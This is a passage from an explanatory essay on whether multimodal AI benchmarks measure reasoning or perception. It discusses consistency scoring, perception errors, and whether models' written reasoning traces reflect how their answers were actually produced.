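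Changing one component at a time avoids some of this sorting. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, models did much better when they first described the picture in words and then solved the puzzle from the description. A weak model working from a strong model's description came close to the strong model's score, so the weak model reasoned better than its unaided score suggested. But the describer can do some of the inference by choosing what to mention, as probably happened when GPT-3 worked from human-written descriptions of strange images.

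A model can also fail a puzzle because it misperceives the image. *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) kept one question and its five options fixed and varied only the image, a maze-like pattern whose overall connections determine the answer. On the easiest level, seven leading models of 2025 scored between 12% and 33%. Only three of the options are ever correct, and always choosing the same one of those three would score 33%. The task required no factual recall and the wording gave no clues to the answer, but the low scores aren't evidence about inference, because the models apparently didn't perceive the pattern's structure.

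### Easy questions, asked again and again

The puzzle studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Google researchers in November 2026, tested 18 much newer models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill but change details such as the names or layout. About 58% of the questions include an image.

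Each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. The stricter score is the chance that four tries drawn at random from the six are all correct, for all four questions in a family. If *c* of the six tries are correct, the chance for one question is

(number of ways to choose 4 from *c*) ÷ (number of ways to choose 4 from 6).

One mistake in six gives 5 ÷ 15, or a third. A model that makes one mistake in a family's 24 tries therefore has a single-try accuracy of 96% on that family and a consistency score of 33%. The five best models averaged 86% on this measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 92.4%.

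A fall from 97% to 86% is small for such a strict rule. If a 97% model made its mistakes at random, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The leading models do better because they keep failing the same few questions. Almost all of Astra's errors were on about eleven questions that it got wrong on every try.

These failures don't seem to come from missing skills, since the models usually solved the other questions in the family. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the other three questions caused few problems. Something about that question seems to have misled nearly all of them.

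Individual human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is lower than the best models' scores on the whole test. They fell short of 100% even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three of four raters solved. Nobody measured how consistent people are across the variants. If a person missed 9% of questions at random, they would get all four questions in a family right about 68% of the time.

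Across all 18 models, an AI judge, Claude Fable 5.2, attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception. A second judge from another company put the share at 72%. The share depends on the mix of questions, and the researchers deliberately chose questions that earlier models got wrong. It is still higher than the 58% we would get if errors were spread evenly across questions and every error on a question with an image were perceptual.

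### Do models see but fail to reason?

These results are nearly the opposite of the usual complaint that models recognise what is in a picture but can't reason about it. The models did worst on vision and best on mathematics, while people showed the opposite order. People found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, and did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved.

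Giving models more time to reason also helped much more on symbolic tasks than on visual ones. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its consistency by 42.4 points on mathematics and rule-following but by only 3.1 points on vision. If the vision questions had needed long chains of inference, this reduction should have lowered consistency on them more.

Whether these errors are failures of reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined. The two largest causes of error were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). Selvaraju and colleagues would call most of these errors perception, but CLEVR's designers would call many of them visual reasoning. More than half of the wrong answers therefore fall in categories that the two definitions treat differently.

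The pattern is also weaker for the best model, Astra, whose consistency was 90.2% on vision and 88.9% on reasoning and language, although the second figure comes from only 18 families. The benchmark also provides little evidence about context and anomalies, since only two of its families are about causes and "what if" questions.

When current models answer easy picture questions wrongly, the cause is probably more often misperceiving the picture than faulty inference. Right answers on VQAv2 still aren't evidence of inference, since most of its questions don't require any. It is also unclear how well models reason about pictures they perceive correctly but should recognize as strange, and GPT-4o made many reasoning errors on such pictures in CAVE.

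### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning steps, or trace, before answering. Reading the trace doesn't settle whether a model reasoned, because the written steps sometimes aren't the ones that produced the answer.

*Humanity's First Exam* reports 132 wrong answers in which a model slipped while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step, then gave a different final answer. Someone who read only the steps would have marked the model right. Most of the 132 came from the smallest models, so this may be rarer in larger ones. The study examined only wrong answers, so it can't show how often a right answer follows bad reasoning. Something similar happened when Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved diagram puzzles despite misdescribing the picture.

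Longer reasoning traces don't necessarily produce more accurate answers. On *VisualPuzzles*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 48.3% without its thinking mode and 48.2% with it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 45.0% without and 42.2% with. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o by about ten points, but they are different models, so the gap may not come from longer reasoning. Claude's traces often included behaviors such as trying an alternative or rechecking a step. These were associated with higher accuracy on MMMU. On *VisualPuzzles* they were more frequent but had no significant relation to accuracy.

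In one puzzle about how chairs are arranged, Claude concluded that, judging by the angles, any of the four options could be correct, then chose option A for having "the cleanest profile view". Claude never worked out the arrangement, although its trace reads like a comparison of the options. *TopoPerception* found that models with stronger reasoning tended to score lower than others from the same company, so extra text can't make up for a model's failure to perceive a pattern.

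These findings also weaken one argument for VisualPuzzles. Song, Ou and colleagues report that 82.1% of the steps in models' solutions to the puzzles were logical reasoning, compared with 71.5% for MMMU, and take this as a sign that the puzzles need more reasoning. But the solutions came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which each solved fewer than half of the puzzles, so their steps are weak evidence of what a correct solution requires.

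Writing a trace sometimes improves a model's answer, as it did when Wang and colleagues trained models to record a chart's values before answering. The written values probably did contribute in that case, but we know this from the change in accuracy, and the text alone wouldn't have shown it. Models also write confident descriptions of images they were never given, so a detailed description doesn't prove that the model had an image to look at.

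A better test would change one step of the trace and check whether the answer changes. Suppose a trace says that the bananas are yellow and therefore ripe. If someone changes "yellow" to "green" and the model, continuing from there, still answers "ripe", the answer didn't depend on the stated colour. If the answer changes, the model can use the fact when it is written down, though it may not have relied on it for its original answer. None of the studies above ran this test on their models' traces.
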